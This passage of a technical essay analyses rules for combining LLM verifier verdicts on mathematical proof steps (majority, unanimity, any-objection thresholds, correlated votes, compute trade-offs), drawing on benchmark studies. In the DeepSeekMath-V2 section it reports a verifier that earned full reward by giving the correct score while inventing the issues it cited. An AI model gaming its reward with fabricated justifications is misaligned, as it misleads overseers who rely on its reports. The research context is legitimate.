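| 9–0 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 8–1 | 99.7% | 96.2% | 86.5% |
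| 7–2 | 98.1% | 81.0% | 51.6% |
| 6–3 | 89.7% | 41.6% | 15.1% |
| 5–4 | 59.2% | 10.6% | 2.9% |

A 6–3 vote is a 67% share in every column, but the chance that the step is correct depends on how common flaws are. A step that wins 6–3 is probably correct where flaws are rare, but it is more likely flawed than correct where half the steps are flawed, or even where 20% are.

The same thing happens with a verifier that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect steps. List tabulates the vote margins needed for a posterior probability of 99% when each juror is right 60% of the time. A guilty verdict needs a margin of 12 votes if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and 29 if only one defendant in 1,000 is guilty.

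A rule such as "trust a step if seven of nine verdicts accept it" may be more or less reliable in ordinary use than on a benchmark. In Hard2Verify, 42% of the labelled steps are flawed, partly because its labelling rule is strict. With a stronger solver or easier problems, fewer steps would be flawed, so a step with the same vote would be more likely to be correct. The pass and catch rates would probably change too, since a stronger solver's flaws may be harder to spot.

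### Votes that share a cause

The calculations so far assumed that votes on steps of the same status are independent. Separate samples may not satisfy this assumption, even though no sample has access to the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, votes that do not influence each other can still be correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking.

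Verdicts from one model have the same weights, the same prompt and the same text in common. Switching to several models does not remove the problem entirely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, note that language-model agents often share training data, biases from alignment training and misleading cues in the prompt. (Their experiments concern final answers, not verdicts on steps.)

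Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyzed how a common cause affects jurors' votes. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty" will conclude that the evidence is misleading, and so will expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumption of independence, the first ten votes would give no reason to expect this.

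In their model, adding jurors brings the majority closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, but cannot correct misleading evidence. Suppose 80% of defendants are guilty, and the evidence points to the right verdict for 95% of guilty defendants and 95% of innocent ones. Then a unanimous "guilty" vote from an unlimited number of jurors still leaves a 1.3% chance that the defendant is innocent. In Condorcet's model, that chance would shrink to zero.

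The comparison with reasoning steps is imperfect because a court may lack the facts that would settle a case, whereas a mathematical step and its context usually contain everything an expert needs to judge it. For reasoning steps, the common cause of error is more often the verifier, which may misread the same step in the same way every time.

### Effective votes

The pairwise correlation r summarises how strongly votes tend to be right or wrong together. If r is 0, a mistake in one vote does not make a mistake in another more likely. If r is 1, all the votes on a step are identical.

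Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every pair of votes has correlation r. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p). Adding up N votes gives N such variances plus N(N − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p) each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of votes that are right:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r).

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The correlated votes therefore fluctuate as much as a smaller number of independent ones, which is the effective number of votes:

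effective votes = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

As N grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At a correlation of r = 0.1, nine votes are equivalent to five independent ones, and 1,000 votes are equivalent to 9.9. At r = 0.4, nine votes are equivalent to 2.1, and the ceiling is 2.5. Measured values can be this low, at least outside mathematics and with different judges on the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 effective votes for nine judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 for 21 judge configurations.

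The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, not how accurate the majority is. Using it to estimate that accuracy can give a result that is too high or too low, because very different patterns of mistakes can produce the same correlation.

### Chance variation and fixed tendencies

Consider one verifier with a fixed prompt, and let q be the probability that a single verdict on a particular step is right. Each sample uses fresh random numbers, so once the step is fixed, the votes really are independent with probability q. The correlation arises because q differs from step to step. If p is the average of q over all the steps, then, as Aksu shows,

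r = (variance of q across steps)/(p(1 − p)).

Voting can then improve one verifier and not another, even if they have the same single-vote accuracy. Suppose the first has an 80% chance of being right on every step. Its errors come entirely from chance variation, so r is 0, and a majority of nine votes is right 98% of the time. The second is always right on 80% of steps and always wrong on the rest. Its errors come entirely from fixed tendencies, so r is 1, and a majority of nine is still right only 80% of the time. Testing each verifier with one sample per step would not distinguish them.

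Voting removes the chance variation, so the majority on each step settles on whichever verdict the verifier is more likely to give. With unlimited votes, the fraction of steps judged correctly is the fraction where q, the probability that a single vote is correct, is above one half, plus half the fraction where q is exactly one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the corresponding result for juries, in which large groups stay fallible because some cases mislead most voters.

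Correlation does not by itself prevent the majority from becoming accurate. Suppose q is 1 on half the steps and 0.6 on the others. The average is again 0.8, r is 0.25, and the effective number of votes can never exceed four. But q is above one half on every step, so with enough votes the majority is right almost every time. Steps on which q is below one half limit the majority's accuracy.

Such steps can also make accuracy rise and then fall as votes are added. In one of Liu's mixtures, q is 0.8 for 60% of items and 0.3 for the other 40%. A single vote is right 60% of the time. Five votes raise this to 63.0%, because errors on the easier items disappear quickly. After that, the slower losses on the harder items outweigh the remaining gains, so accuracy falls to 60.7% with 25 votes and approaches 60%, the accuracy of a single vote. Liu cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on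 multiple-choice physics questions also rose and then fell with more votes. A small trial that shows improvement up to five votes is therefore weak support for using 50.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, but it is hard to satisfy both assumptions at once. Votes on a single step are plausibly independent, but the verifier will be worse than chance on some steps. The verifier can be better than chance when averaged over all steps, but then the votes are no longer independent. The encyclopedia entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. A weaker condition avoids this tension by requiring only that values of q a given distance above one half be at least as common as values the same distance below. Extra votes then never reduce average accuracy, although it can level off well below 100%.

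### Easy flaws and hard flaws

Suppose 20% of steps are flawed. Of these flaws, 70% are easy, and each vote has a 0.8 chance of catching one. The other 30% are hard, and each vote has only a 0.1 chance of catching one. Each vote passes a sound step with probability 0.95. The average catch rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, which is above one half and looks reasonable.

Now suppose all nine verdicts accept a step. For every 100,000 steps, the expected numbers that get this result are:

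- sound steps: 80,000 × 0.95^9, or about 50,420
- easy flaws: 14,000 × 0.2^9, or about 0.007
- hard flaws: 6,000 × 0.9^9, or about 2,325

About 4.4% of the unanimously accepted steps are flawed. This is more than 300 times the rate predicted from the average catch rate alone, assuming independent votes. That calculation gives 20,000 × 0.41^9, or 6.5 flawed steps, which would be 0.013% of the accepted steps. Nearly all the remaining flawed steps are hard ones, because nine votes filter out almost all the easy ones.

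The odds formula can handle this case if averages over the kinds of step replace the single rates:

odds that the step is correct = (1 − f)/f × (average of a^k × (1 − a)^(N − k) over sound steps)/(average of (1 − c)^k × c^(N − k) over flawed steps).

The independent calculation wrongly averages the catch rate across steps before raising it to a power. The power has to be applied to each step before averaging, because a small group of steps with a high chance of acceptance dominates the average when k is large.

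The next table extends the comparison to other numbers of votes. Each entry is the percentage of accepted steps that are flawed.

| Votes | Majority accepts: two kinds of flaw | Majority accepts: independent votes | All accept: two kinds of flaw | All accept: independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 0.013% |
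| 25 | 7.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | under 0.0001% |

With a few votes and a simple majority, the two calculations barely differ, so a test that counted only majority verdicts might not reveal the hard flaws. Adding votes beyond nine improves the majority verdict by almost nothing. With nine, the majority already catches 98% of the easy flaws but fewer than one in 1,000 of the hard ones, and with more votes it catches even fewer of the hard ones. At least 7.0% of the steps the majority accepts are flawed, however many votes the user samples.

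Unanimity keeps improving because, in this example, a vote is twice as likely to be against a hard flaw (0.1) as against a sound step (0.05). However, only 28% of sound steps get through 25 votes with none against them. If votes were against hard flaws no more often than against sound steps, the unanimous figure could not fall below 7.0% either. Real cases may be worse than this example. *STRIVE* reports items that all 11 of its judge configurations got wrong, and no way of counting the votes would help with those.

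Among flawed steps in this example, the variance of q is 0.103, so r is 0.43 and nine votes are worth about two independent ones. This low effective number of votes is some warning, but we can't tell from it alone whether the variation comes from flaws that the verifier nearly always misses or from flaws that it catches with varying ease.

### When agreement is reliable evidence

A count of k acceptances out of N is evidence that a step is correct if and only if sound steps produce that count more often than flawed steps do. Each frequency must be averaged over the easy and hard steps of its kind. The count justifies a confidence of 1 − e if and only if the odds formula, using those averages, gives odds of at least (1 − e)/e. For example, 99% confidence requires odds of at least 99 to 1.

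For a majority verdict to become reliable on every step as N grows, the following conditions are sufficient:

1. Given the step, each verdict is a fresh sample that does not depend on the other verdicts.
2. The verifier accepts each sound step with probability of at least 1/2 + g, for some fixed g above zero.
3. The verifier rejects each flawed step with probability of at least 1/2 + g.

The probability that the majority is wrong about any given step is then at most exp(−2Ng²). The second and third conditions must hold for each step separately, so a benchmark average above one half does not show that they hold.

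Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates two requirements that these conditions combine. The first is a gap, meaning that the verifier's chance of accepting any given input is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. A majority vote over 83 independent runs then misidentifies which side of the gap an input is on at most 1% of the time. The second is soundness, meaning that the inputs the verifier tends to accept are correct. If a verifier accepts a step with a hard-to-detect flaw nine times in ten, it satisfies the gap requirement on that step but violates soundness. Lu stresses that repeated agreement can show that the verifier leans strongly towards acceptance, but not that the acceptance is justified.

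In practice some steps will break the second or third condition, and a user can ask how many are tolerable. Let b be the fraction of flawed steps that the verifier accepts more than half the time, and d the fraction of sound steps that it rejects more than half the time. If no step sits exactly at one half, then with many votes the fraction of majority-accepted steps that are flawed approaches

f × b/(f × b + (1 − f) × (1 − d)).

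In the worked example, f is 0.2, b is 0.3 and d is 0, which gives the 7.0% in the table. To reduce that to 1% at the same base rate, the share of flawed steps that the verifier misjudges more than half the time would have to be at most 4%.

The votes alone are not enough to estimate b. In the example, a sound step receives an average of 8.55 acceptances out of nine verdicts and a step with a hard flaw receives 8.1, and a unanimous vote looks the same for both. Estimating b requires several verdicts on each of a set of steps already known from another source to be sound or flawed. The set must contain enough flawed steps typical of the verifier's actual use to include hard flaws.

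## Choosing between majority, unanimity and rejection on any objection

With nine verdicts on a step, a majority vote rejects the step if at least five are objections. A user can instead pick any threshold t from 1 to 9 and reject the step when at least t verdicts are objections. Setting t to 1 gives the any-objection rule, under which a step passes only if all nine verdicts are acceptances. Setting t to 9 requires a unanimous rejection. A threshold of 2, 3 or 4 is a quorum smaller than a majority.

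Recent systems use different thresholds. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, accepts a final proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 verdicts are passes. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a many-agent system for mathematical research that rejects a proof for one concrete fatal defect, however many approving reviews it receives.

### The arithmetic of a single objection

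If a single verdict has pass rate a and catch rate c, and the N verdicts on a step are independent, the any-objection rule accepts a sound step with probability a^N and misses a flawed one with probability (1 − c)^N. The lenient verifier from the discussion of vote counts has a pass rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.4. With nine votes from this verifier, the any-objection rule catches 99% of flawed steps but accepts only 39% of sound ones, while a majority vote catches 27% and accepts 99.9%.

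The loss depends heavily on how often a single verdict wrongly rejects a sound step. If the verifier accepts 98% of sound steps on each vote instead of 90%, then 83% of them pass all nine votes, and the catch rate is still 99%.

Rejecting a step on any objection can also catch flaws that a majority almost never would. For the hard flaws in the earlier example, which each vote has a 10% chance of catching, at least one of nine votes objects in 61% of cases, and adding votes raises that figure towards 100%.

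### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose that passing a flawed step costs L times as much as rejecting a sound one. Rejection is the better choice when L times the probability that the step is flawed exceeds the probability that it is correct, or in other words when the odds that the step is correct are below L. With f as the share of steps that are flawed and j objections among N votes, the odds formula for vote counts gives the condition for rejecting:

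(1 − f)/f × (a/(1 − c))^(N − j) × ((1 − a)/c)^j < L.

Changing one acceptance to an objection divides the left side by ac/((1 − a)(1 − c)), which is 6 for the example verifier. Each extra objection therefore lowers the odds, so the best threshold is the smallest j that satisfies the condition. The table shows the result for nine votes when 20% of steps are flawed.

| Objections needed to reject | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Balanced F1 | Best if L is between |
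|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any objection) | 38.7% | 99.0% | 55.7 | 26 and 154 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 92.9% | 84.5 | 4.3 and 26 |
| 3 | 94.7% | 76.8% | 84.8 | 0.71 and 4.3 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 51.7% | 68.0 | 0.12 and 0.71 |
| 5 (majority) | 99.9% | 26.7% | 42.1 | 0.02 and 0.12 |

If passing a flawed step is as bad as rejecting a sound one, three objections should be enough to reject the step. Majority is the best of these rules only if rejecting a sound step is at least eight times as bad as passing a flawed one. Rejecting on any objection is justified only if passing a flawed step is at least 26 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If it is more than 154 times as bad, even nine acceptances are not enough evidence to pass the step.

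The best rule depends as much on how often steps are flawed as on how bad each kind of mistake is. If only 2% of steps are flawed, the odds that a step is correct start about 12 times higher, and a majority becomes the best rule when accepting a flawed step is as bad as rejecting a correct one.

Rejecting on a set number of objections, smaller than a majority, has worked outside mathematics. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 different models judge whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models objected raised this to 30.9%, with a pass rate of 95.5%. Setting the threshold at four required feedback that people had already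 labelled.

Costs are often hard to state, and Nie and colleagues avoid doing so. They cap the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, then choose the threshold that rejects the most invalid ones within the cap. What remains goes to human experts. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, the experts read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c)/(p × a)

solutions for each valid one that reaches them, where a and c are now the pass and catch rates of the whole procedure. With 5% of solutions valid and a pass rate of 95%, a catch rate of 40% means reading 13 solutions per valid one, and a catch rate of 70% means reading seven.

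A false rejection costs less if the solver can simply write the step again. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse a system that keeps generating candidates for a step until one passes all t of its checks. If the solver gets a candidate wrong with probability e, the odds that an accepted step is wrong are

e/(1 − e) × ((1 − c)/a)^t.

Every additional check lowers these odds if a + c is greater than 1. For the example verifier and a solver that errs 20% of the time, one check leaves 14% of accepted steps wrong and nine checks leave 0.6%. A chain of ten accepted steps is fully correct 94% of the time with nine checks, compared with 21% with one. With nine checks, each step takes an average of 3.2 attempts and about 29 checks, compared with 1.2 of each with one check. The calculation assumes the same catch rate for every flaw, but a solver that keeps repeating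 a hard-to-spot mistake would eventually get it accepted.

### Pessimistic verification

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the main experimental evidence for the any-objection rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They argue that verifiers fail mostly by missing errors, and that a single check is unlikely to find an error but repeated checks improve the odds. They tested three versions of the rule, which all reject a proof as soon as one check reports an error but differ in how much text each check covers.

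The simple version runs the same check of the whole proof n times in parallel. The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines and runs one check per chunk, telling the model to look closely at that part. The progressive version combines the two:

1. The verifier checks the whole proof.
2. If it reports no error, the system splits the proof in half and has the verifier check each half.
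3. If both halves pass, the system splits them again and continues in the same way, for up to n rounds.

Checking stops after the first round that finds an error, so a proof with an obvious mistake needs only one check. A proof that keeps passing receives up to 2^n − 1 checks over n rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + …). A minimum piece size, measured in lines, keeps the system from cutting the proof too finely.

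Huang and colleagues compared the simple version with majority voting on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. They counted a proof as correct only if it had received all seven marks. As they increased the number of samples, the performance of majority voting barely changed, while the any-objection rule kept improving. They scored verdicts on whole proofs rather than individual steps, even for the versions that read a proof in pieces.

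Both methods in that comparison checked the whole proof repeatedly, so the difference comes from how the verdicts were counted. Huang and colleagues then left majority voting out of their other experiments, so they did not make this comparison on Hard2Verify.

The progressive version, limited to three rounds (seven checks), raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 on the 300 proofs from 0.780 to 0.849. The pass rate fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, while the catch rate rose from about 68% (calculated from the baseline's F1 and pass rate) to 84.2%. The gain reflects closer reading as well as the stricter rule, because the baseline was a single check of the whole proof.

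If all flawed proofs are equally hard to detect, a verifier that catches 68% of them in one check should catch more with a majority vote. If the majority vote doesn't catch more, that would suggest some flaws are easy to detect and others are hard. Rejecting a proof on any objection can catch more of the hard flaws than a single check does, while a majority vote cannot.

Huang and colleagues also used the rule while solving problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote a proof, a verifier looked for errors, and the model revised the proof until it passed. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 with 12 simple checks per proof, and 22 with up to four progressive rounds. Each method's score comes from one final proof per problem, and on one problem the score dropped from 6 to 4 with either form of verification.

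### How sound the objections are

The any-objection rule assumes that an objection usually points to a real flaw. To test this, Huang and colleagues examined proofs that the graders had marked correct but the progressive version had rejected. They read the verifier's objections and sorted the cases into three groups: critical errors that undermined the proof and that the graders had missed, minor errors that were typos or easily repaired slips, and nonsensical objections that rested on the verifier's misunderstanding.

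| Kind of objection | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 9 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Minor error | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 2 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| All cases reviewed | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Only 2 of GPT-5's 20 objections were nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model. So many of the stronger models' apparent false rejections came from errors in the benchmark's labels. GPT-5-mini rejected about 14% of the supposedly correct proofs. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, it rejected about 3% of the proofs for nonsensical reasons, or 7% if minor objections also count as mistakes.

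Whether extra checks help depends on whether the verifier's objections are real or nonsensical. A sound proof gives no grounds for a real objection, so a verifier that raises only real ones could check it a hundred times without wrongly rejecting it. Nonsensical objections can be raised against any proof, and under the any-objection rule a single one is enough to reject it. If each check has a 10% chance of producing one, 61% of sound proofs fail within nine checks. A majority vote would discard nearly all of these objections because five of the nine checks would rarely produce one.

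The sample is small, and Huang and colleagues judged objections raised by their own method. They also reviewed only rejected proofs labeled "correct", so their review doesn't show how many flawed proofs the verifier rejected for the wrong reason.

Nie and colleagues found that the value of the any-objection rule depended heavily on the material. They gave GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini 16 votes on each whole solution. Under the any-objection rule, both models rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions on Putnam competition problems and on a set of research problems. On Hard2Verify, however, GPT-5-mini caught 82.9% of the invalid solutions under the same rule without rejecting any of the 37 valid ones. The valid Putnam solutions were official ones from the competition's archive. Such solutions are often terse, which may have drawn objections about missing detail, though the experiment did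 not test this.

### The rule applied to single steps

Huang and colleagues' results concern whole proofs, but *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* applies the same rule to each step of Hard2Verify. Its method checks a proof module by module in up to eight runs and counts a step as flawed if any run flags it.

The paper plots recall (the share of flawed steps that are flagged) against precision (the share of flagged steps that really are flawed), with one point for each number of runs. Another run can add flags but not remove them, so recall can't fall. Precision tends to fall because the first few runs find the easy errors, while later runs keep adding false alarms. After eight runs, both the modular method and a plain judge of the whole proof had found around 90% of the flawed steps, but the modular method had higher recall at any given precision.

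The user can choose a point on the curve to suit the task. For example, a user about to publish a proof may want all eight runs, while one who has to read every objection may prefer two.

Research papers were much harder. The paper's test set contains 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. Each also raised several objections per paper that matched no disclosed error, although some may be real mistakes nobody had reported.

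Expert referees had described 24 errors in a smaller set of 16 research proofs. One run of the modular method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of them at a precision of 77%, and more runs raised recall to 71%, a gain of about one error. The plain judge's recall started at 54% and hardly changed with more runs. So the any-objection rule added little here, probably because separate runs kept missing the same errors. To save money, the runs of the modular method also shared one rewritten version of each proof, which may have made them more alike.

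### Checking the objections

Improving the objections is a more direct way to make the any-objection rule safe. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and verifies proofs. Its verifier lists the issues it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

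At first, training rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores. Shao and colleagues noticed that the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the issues. They had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the stated issues exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, so they aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

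For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 candidate proofs and produces 64 analyses of each. It ranks the proofs by average score and pairs each of the best 64 with eight of its analyses, favoring those that report issues. The model then writes a revised proof from each pair. The search ends after 16 rounds or when one proof passes all 64 of its checks. The system therefore uses average scores to choose which proofs to revise, and rejection on any objection to decide whether to stop early. Experts who graded the best proofs found that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks.

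Such a strict stopping rule needs a verifier that very rarely objects to a sound proof. If checks are independent, a sound proof has an even chance of passing all 64 only if each check accepts it about 98.9% of the time. With a 90% acceptance rate, only about one sound proof in 850 would pass. An error gets through 4% of the time if each check has a 5% chance of catching it, and 53% of the time if each check has a 1% chance. The search also generates thousands of candidates, so a proof with a hard-to-spot error has many chances to appear.

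Shao and colleagues combined several thresholds to label new proofs automatically. The verifier produced several analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier made several judgments of each analysis that reported an issue. An analysis counted as valid if a majority of those judgments confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough analyses with that score were valid. It received a 1 if no analysis found a legitimate issue. If neither condition was met, the team discarded the proof or sent it to experts. The majority vote thus decided only whether a particular objection held, while a small number of confirmed objections could give a proof a low score. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

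### Averaged scores and low dispersion

When a verifier returns a score instead of a yes or no, a user can average the scores. An average is useful for ranking candidates, but it can hide a serious objection. If 63 analyses give a proof a 1 and one gives it a 0, the average is still 0.98.

One remedy is to require that the scores also lie close together. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) does this for steps in reasoning about images. Three copies of one model, with different prompts, score each proposed step from 0 to 1. One judges whether the image supports the step, one whether the step follows logically, and one whether it is relevant. A formula then pulls the three scores towards one another, moving some less than others. The step passes if the adjusted scores have a mean above 0.6 and an average distance from that mean below 0.1.

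Three scores of 0.7 pass this test. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have the same mean, but after adjustment they become about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. Their average distance from the mean is 0.11, so the step fails. One judge's strong objection blocks the step here, though a mild doubt would not.

Sinha and colleagues used six image benchmarks to compare ways of combining the scores. The system chose each next step from three candidates, and they measured the accuracy of the final answer, not of the verdicts on steps.

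| Way of choosing the next step | Average final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| No verification | 66.3% |
| Highest minimum score | 66.9% |
| Majority of judges above 0.5, then highest mean | 67.1% |
| Highest mean score | 68.7% |
| Sinha and colleagues' method | 70.2% |

Choosing by the lowest score, the nearest equivalent of the any-objection rule, barely beat no verification. Most of the full method's advantage came from ranking the candidates, since removing the rejection test lowered performance by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. The dispersion test adds little when verdicts are yes-or-no, because the dispersion depends only on the share of votes that accept the step. If that share is s, the votes' average distance from their mean is 2s(1 − s). A limit of 0.1 on unadjusted votes therefore requires about 95% of them to agree, which with nine votes means all of them.

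Disagreement can also serve as a reason to withhold a verdict. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had Qwen2-Math-72B judge 1,152 steps from solutions to competition problems, of which 11.2% were flawed. One sample at a low temperature supplied the verdict on each step. Ten more at a temperature of 1 supplied an estimate p of the probability that the step is flawed, and from it an entropy:

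H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when the samples all agree and highest when they are evenly split. Verdicts on steps with low entropy were more often right. Given one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the lower entropy about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As Ye and colleagues set aside more of the uncertain steps, the F1 score for finding errors in the rest rose. Entropy computed from the vote counts alone did worse than entropy that also used the probability the model gave to each "yes" or "no".

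This approach covers fewer steps but gives better verdicts on those that remain. It does not correct a lenient verifier, because entropy is the same whether the votes are 9–1 for a step or 9–1 against it. No measure of agreement helps when every judge is confidently wrong, a limitation that Sinha and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

### When a majority is the better rule

Majority voting looks bad with the lenient verifier in the examples, but it looks good with one that is too critical. Suppose a verifier accepts only 70% of sound steps but rejects 80% of flawed ones. A majority of nine independent votes accepts 90% of the sound steps and rejects 98% of the flawed ones. The any-objection rule rejects virtually every flawed step but accepts only 4% of the sound ones.

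The any-objection rule does worse on long traces because each step is another chance for a false alarm. The next table assumes nine separate verdicts on every step, with a pass rate of 98% and a catch rate of 40%. A trace passes only if every step passes.

| Objections needed to reject a step | Flawed steps rejected | Sound 10-step traces accepted | Sound 40-step traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
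| 1 | 99.0% | 16% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 88% | 59% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 (majority) | 26.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the any-objection rule, a pass rate that is acceptable for a single step is far too low for a 40-step trace. Requiring a majority to object fixes this but misses most flaws, and requiring three objections does much better than either rule. Trace length is therefore a reason to require more than one objection, but it supports requiring a full majority only if the verifier catches most flaws in a single vote.

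The figures in the table also hold only if false alarms are scattered at random. If the verifier instead always objects to the same 2% of sound steps, 82% of sound 10-step traces pass, whichever threshold the user chooses.

Technical failures also cause false alarms. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof-search system in which two verifiers rejected a proof on its merits while a third returned an API error. The system recorded the error as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. If 2% of calls fail, failed calls alone make the any-objection rule with nine votes reject 17% of steps. A system should repeat failed calls instead of counting them as objections.

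Some verifiers need a threshold well above a majority. Nie and colleagues used 100 valid Putnam solutions, separate from their test problems, to look for a threshold at which GPT-OSS-120B would reject no more than 10% of valid solutions, with 90% confidence. They found that this required 15 objections out of 16 votes. On the test problems, this threshold rejected one of 50 valid solutions and 17 of 58 invalid ones. No threshold met a 5% limit, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received objections in all 16 votes.

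## Dividing compute between more votes, longer checks and disputed steps

Sixteen verdicts on a solution take about sixteen times as much compute as one. A user could instead use that compute for longer reasoning behind each verdict or for more candidate solutions. Whether every step should get the same number of votes matters only after that choice. The length of each check should come first, because extra votes catch more flaws only if a single verdict on a flawed step is usually right, and longer reasoning can change whether that condition holds.

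### More votes or longer reasoning

Some models let the user set how long they reason before they answer. Pandit and colleagues used this setting to compare longer checks with more votes on Hard2Verify. Raising the effort from low to high increased the step-level balanced F1 of all three models they tried. (The low-effort figure for GPT-5 is calculated from the relative gain in the paper.)

| Verifier | Low effort | High effort |
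|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 |
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.83 |

They then tried to reach gpt-oss-20B's high-effort score by voting. For each solution they sampled 32 low-effort replies, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random with replacement, and took a majority vote on each step. They repeated the draw ten times for each number of votes. Balanced F1 barely changed from that of a single reply. The two methods did not use equal numbers of tokens, but the curve was flat up to 16 votes, so the exact number of tokens in a high-effort reply matters little to the comparison.

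Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to check steps one after another, so reasoning longer about each step helps more than making several rushed judgments.

A low catch rate could also explain the result. The paper gives gpt-oss-20B's pass and catch rates only at high effort, where they are 93.1% and 57.3%. If the pass rate was also about 93% at low effort, the low-effort balanced F1 of 59.69 implies a catch rate of about 44%. The catch rate could reach 50% only if the pass rate fell to about 74%, lower than any general-purpose model's in the study at full effort. A single low-effort verdict therefore probably missed most flawed steps, and a majority of such verdicts would miss them too.

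If a low-effort verdict had the same 44% chance of catching every flawed step, a majority vote of 15 verdicts would catch only 32% of them, and balanced F1 would drop to about 48. The score stayed flat instead, which suggests that low-effort verdicts nearly always catch some flaws and nearly always miss others.

Both explanations may be true, since hurried reading could cause the low catch rate. They differ on whether the low-effort replies contain useful objections that the majority discards. Counting how many of the 32 replies flagged each flawed step that the majority missed could settle this. If ten replies flagged a step, a lower threshold would recover the flaw from the same samples. If none did, low-effort reading cannot find that flaw, and only a different kind of check will help.

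Two further experiments would separate the explanations. The first is to give the low-effort verifier one step per call. If working through the whole sequence is the obstacle, this should close much of the gap. The second is to vote with GPT-5 at low effort. Its balanced F1 of 76 requires a catch rate of at least 61%, so a catch rate below one half can't be what limits its majority vote. If voting still failed to help, the sequential explanation would look stronger, unless GPT-5's misses were also concentrated on a fixed set of hard flaws.

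The any-objection rule worked on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that repeated samples can contain useful objections. That test used a different model and prompt, so gpt-oss-20B's replies may not have varied as much.

Under either explanation, a user whose verifier misses most flaws should lengthen the checks before adding votes. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B catches 57% of flawed steps, just above half. If all flawed steps were equally hard, a majority vote over nine high-effort verdicts would raise that to 67%. Pandit and colleagues did not test voting at high effort, so this gain is unconfirmed.

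### Asking a verifier to check again

A user can also lengthen a check by prompting the verifier to go over its work again. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared this sequential method with parallel sampling, in which they averaged the scores of several independent checks. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, is a process reward model that writes out a check of every step before it scores the solution. To lengthen a single check, they used prompts such as "Let me double check" and "Did I miss something?"

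Both versions had the same token budget, enough for two or four checks, and their scores were used to choose among solutions written by Qwen-2.5-14B. Neither version was clearly better, though parallel sampling had a slight advantage when there were eight solutions to choose from. Adding more parallel checks soon stopped helping, and eight were about as good as four.

These results are compatible with Hard2Verify's. ThinkPRM already reasons at length before its first verdict, so each of its parallel samples includes a long check. The tasks also differ. Khalifa and colleagues measured whether the chosen solution had the right final answer, and they averaged scores instead of taking a majority on each step.

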